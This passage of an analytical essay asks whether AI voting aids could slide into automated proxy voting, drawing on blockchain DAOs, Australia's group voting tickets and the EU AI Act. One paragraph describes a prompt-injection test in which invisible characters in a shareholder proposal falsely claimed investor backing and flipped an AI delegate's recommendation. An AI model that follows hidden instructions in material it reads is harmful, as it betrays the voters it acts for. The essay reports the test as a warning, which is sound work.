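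In the survey, 65.8 percent of respondents said AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it decided more accurately than humans. If they mean it, better advice would not lead them to want automation, contrary to the slippery-slope argument. However, 36.6 percent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives do, and the Collective Intelligence Project itself suspects that attitudes to delegation may change.

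The survey has other limits. Two-thirds of participants were under 35, all had signed up online, and the questions were about community decisions rather than elections. People who reject automation in a survey may also drift into it in practice. Low and Duys built Habermolt, the website where agents debate for their users. They report in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* that getting users to come back and correct their agents was at least as hard as representing their views faithfully. They think people don't bother to check when the outcome won't change anything, and many voters feel that way about water board elections.

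### AI delegates in blockchain organizations

If the law keeps voting aids advisory, automated voting should appear first where no such law applies, such as in decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs). A DAO is a group that runs a shared fund or piece of software through votes on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Members usually hold tokens, and more tokens mean more votes. Whoever has the key to a member's tokens can vote with them, and the system doesn't require the key holder to be a person. Votes are usually public, so ballot secrecy isn't an obstacle either.

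DAO members also have a reason to want help, because new proposals arrive every month. Andrew Hall reports in *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It* that NEAR, a blockchain project, is building AI delegates for them in response to demand. Nobody seems to have published how many votes such delegates cast. The case therefore shows that developers will build proxies where the law permits them, but not that members who start with advice go on to automate their votes. Company votes are better evidence of that, since funds already robo-vote and JPMorgan has moved to its own AI tool, Proxy IQ.

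Hall's experiment also gives DAO members a reason not to automate their votes. He hid a message in a shareholder proposal, using characters that people can't see but a model can read. The message falsely claimed that BlackRock and other large investors supported the proposal, and his agent switched its recommendation from no to yes. Hall is not a hacker, but he needed only about ten minutes to find a way to change the advice. He receives consulting income from a cryptocurrency investment firm, so his warning against automated voting is not what one would expect from his financial interests.

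A DAO vote can release money from the shared fund, so members whose delegates fell for such a trick might find out quickly and switch the delegates off. A citizen would get no such signal after a bad vote on Measure 12. DAO members can also sell their tokens and leave, an option the citizen doesn't have. So even if DAO members learned to use proxies safely, citizens might not.

### Australia's group voting tickets

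Australia is the best real example of advice turning into a default, and of a country reversing that change. Australians elect senators by ranking candidates. When a state elects six senators, a candidate needs about one-seventh of the vote, or 14.3 percent, to win a seat. If a candidate is eliminated, each of their votes passes to that voter's next choice.

Australian Senate voters once had to number every candidate, and many made mistakes. In 1983, officials rejected 9.9 percent of Senate ballots and 2.1 percent of lower house ballots. Most voters were already copying their ranking from a party's how-to-vote card. From 1984, they could adopt a party's complete registered ranking, called a group voting ticket, by writing "1" in the party's box above a line on the ballot. The Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest no. 96 2015–16* describes this as an attempt to formalize what voters were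 already doing.

The voter still chose the party, but the party then ranked the candidates for her. She could depart from that ranking only by voting below the line and numbering every candidate herself. In 2013, 96 percent of voters used the single "1" above the line, according to Parliament of Australia's *Senate voting reform and the 2016 Senate election*.

The designers didn't expect much to change. According to Michael Maley, a former election official quoted in Muller (2018), *The new Senate voting system and the 2016 election*, they overlooked that only parties with enough volunteers could hand out paper cards at polling places, while any group on the ballot could register a ticket. Tiny parties began to register tickets that passed votes to one another, a practice that became known as preference harvesting. In 2013, Ricky Muir of the Australian Motoring Enthusiast Party won a seat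 in Victoria with 0.51 percent of first-preference votes, about one twenty-eighth of what he needed. The rest came from other candidates' voters, few of whom can have known that their votes might end up with him.

A parliamentary committee unanimously recommended abolishing the tickets in 2014. Its chair, Tony Smith, wrote that voters had "no practical way of knowing" where their votes would go. The government needed the votes of small-party senators for its other bills, and little happened for almost two years. In February 2016 it introduced a bill, which passed parliament in under four weeks after the Senate sat for more than 28 hours straight. Labor opposed the bill, though it had supported the committee's report. The High Court unanimously dismissed a challenge to the law in May.

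Several things made the reversal possible. The tickets and the results were public, so anyone could see that a candidate with almost no support had won. The larger parties had lost seats to preference harvesting, which gave them a reason to end it. The change needed only an ordinary law, not a constitutional amendment. The new system also kept much of the convenience, because voters had to number only six parties instead of every candidate.

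Critics had warned that many voters would fail to adapt. According to the Australian Electoral Commission, the share of invalid Senate ballots rose from 2.96 percent in 2013 to 3.94 percent in 2016, and 93.5 percent of valid ballots were still marked above the line. But those voters now ranked the parties themselves. According to the commission's *Numbers of preferences*, 89.8 percent of all Senate ballots had at least as many preferences as the instructions asked for.

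Muller also found that many voters' rankings did not match the how-to-vote recommendations of the party they had put first. This is probably the most important result for voting aids, because nearly everyone had accepted the parties' rankings when rejecting them meant numbering every candidate, but many expressed other preferences when they had to write a few numbers anyway. High acceptance of a pre-filled ballot would likewise be poor evidence that voters agreed with it.

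Australia's experience partly supports both sides of the slippery-slope argument. Advice became a default, but it never led to votes being cast without voters, who still had to mark a party. Australia ended the default 32 years after the tickets began and 12 years after a senator first won through them with under 2 percent of the vote. A slanted AI default might last longer, because chatbots don't publish their advice as Australian parties published their tickets. If the slant favoured the parties in power, those parties would also have less reason to remove it.

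### What the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act doesn't ban voting aids, but it classifies AI systems as high-risk if their makers intend them to influence an election, a referendum or how people vote. Companies can sell high-risk systems in the EU only if they meet requirements such as assessing the risks. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) require that the system have this purpose and that people be directly exposed to its output, whether or not it changes any votes.

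The draft names AI-based voting advice applications as an example, because personalized recommendations can steer voters toward particular parties. The table also covers other designs, but its last three rows are interpretations, since the draft doesn't address those designs directly.

| Aid | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Election office's chatbot that gives voting times and places | Not high-risk |
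| VAA with fixed questions and fixed scoring | Outside the Act, because it is not an AI system |
| AI tool that matches voters with parties | High-risk |
| General chatbot that refuses voting advice or gives only neutral information | Not high-risk |
| General chatbot without such safeguards | Apparently high-risk |
| AI tool that flags mismatches or pre-fills ballots | Probably high-risk |
| AI proxy whose owner never sees its choices | Unclear |

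The last row is odd because a proxy that votes without showing its owner anything may not meet the exposure condition, even though it influences the election more directly than any adviser. Election law would presumably stop such a proxy first. The fixed-score VAA is also odd, since its ranking can sway votes whether or not the software counts as AI.

General chatbots matter most, because far more people use them. European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) welcomes the draft but says its rule for these chatbots is hard to find in the text, and asks the Commission to specify which safeguards are sufficient. If an initial refusal counts as a safeguard even when the chatbot then names a party, as Liberties observed in Hungary, companies could stay outside the high-risk rules with a disclaimer. The Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

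The Act exempts some systems that don't materially influence a decision, but a company probably couldn't claim the exemption just because voters confirm the aid's recommendations. Systems that profile people don't qualify, and an aid that works out someone's politics is almost certainly profiling them. Elsewhere, the draft warns that automation bias can let the output of an AI lie detector influence a border officer, even when the officer formally makes the decision. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) reports that the draft takes a similar approach to hiring software.

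The Act also addresses automation bias. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can do so effectively and stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the output. But these overseers are people whom an organization assigns to the job, so they don't include Marta, who uses an aid at home. A company might comply by training its own staff while its users went on confirming everything the aid suggested.

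These rules will apply to voting aids from 2 December 2027, instead of the original date of August 2026. They were delayed partly because the technical standards are late, according to the European Parliament's guide *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The standards bodies had published only one standard by the time of that update. The rules therefore won't be in force for voting aids during France's presidential election in spring 2027. They also won't cover an aid already on the market unless its design later changes significantly, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

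### Where a legal line would be easiest to hold

In March 2026, Brazil's electoral court banned chatbots from giving voting advice, according to Erikson. Erikson prefers independent audits because a ban also deprives voters of useful help. A ban is hard to enforce too, because regulators would have to decide what counts as advice in millions of private conversations. Even a summary can sway voters as a recommendation would if it gives only one side's arguments.

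Lawmakers could instead require the voter to act before her vote counts, but officials can't easily check whether she did when voting is online. If Marta's agent can control her browser, it can press "submit" for her, and the election office receives the same ballot either way.

The easiest rule to enforce is probably one that lets AI aids recommend votes but not mark ballots. Officials already control the ballot, so they can refuse to let outside software fill it in or submit it. The rule would need little enforcement with paper ballots. Regulators also wouldn't need to read anyone's conversations to test whether a product fills in ballots. The law would need an exception for machines that mark a ballot exactly as a disabled voter instructs, since these machines don't choose how to vote.

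This line wouldn't stop Marta from following the aid's advice without thinking, though she would at least have to mark each contest herself. The line would be much weaker if her country moved its elections online. A government that adopts online voting for convenience may therefore make AI proxies much easier to introduce, even if nobody mentions AI in the debate.

### The case for letting people opt in

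A ban on proxies would also stop people who want one and understand what they are giving up. If Marta may confirm thirty recommendations unread, it seems odd to forbid her from letting the software vote for her. An official proxy could even be safer, because the law could require audits, limit the proxy to contests she chose and make her renew it every year. She has none of these protections when she confirms everything unread.

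The objection is that Marta's choice to use a proxy affects people who don't use one. If many AIs share a slant, proxies carry all of it into the vote, while voters who weigh an AI's advice may pass on only a little. If enough people had proxies, ballots could grow too long for anyone without one. Marta also may not opt in freely, since an employer could press her to get a proxy and show them its settings.

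These are good reasons not to start with public elections. The case for opting in is stronger where the alternative is having no voice at all. Low and Duys give the example of a tenants' committee deciding whether to approve a rent increase. Marta can't attend every meeting, and an agent that speaks for her and that she can correct may be better than her absence. Low and Duys admit that predicting what someone wants falls far short of having a mandate to act for her. But a trial in such a committee could test whether advice leads to automation, which the slippery-slope argument mostly assumes, by recording how many people start with advice, how many later switch to automation, and how many switch back.
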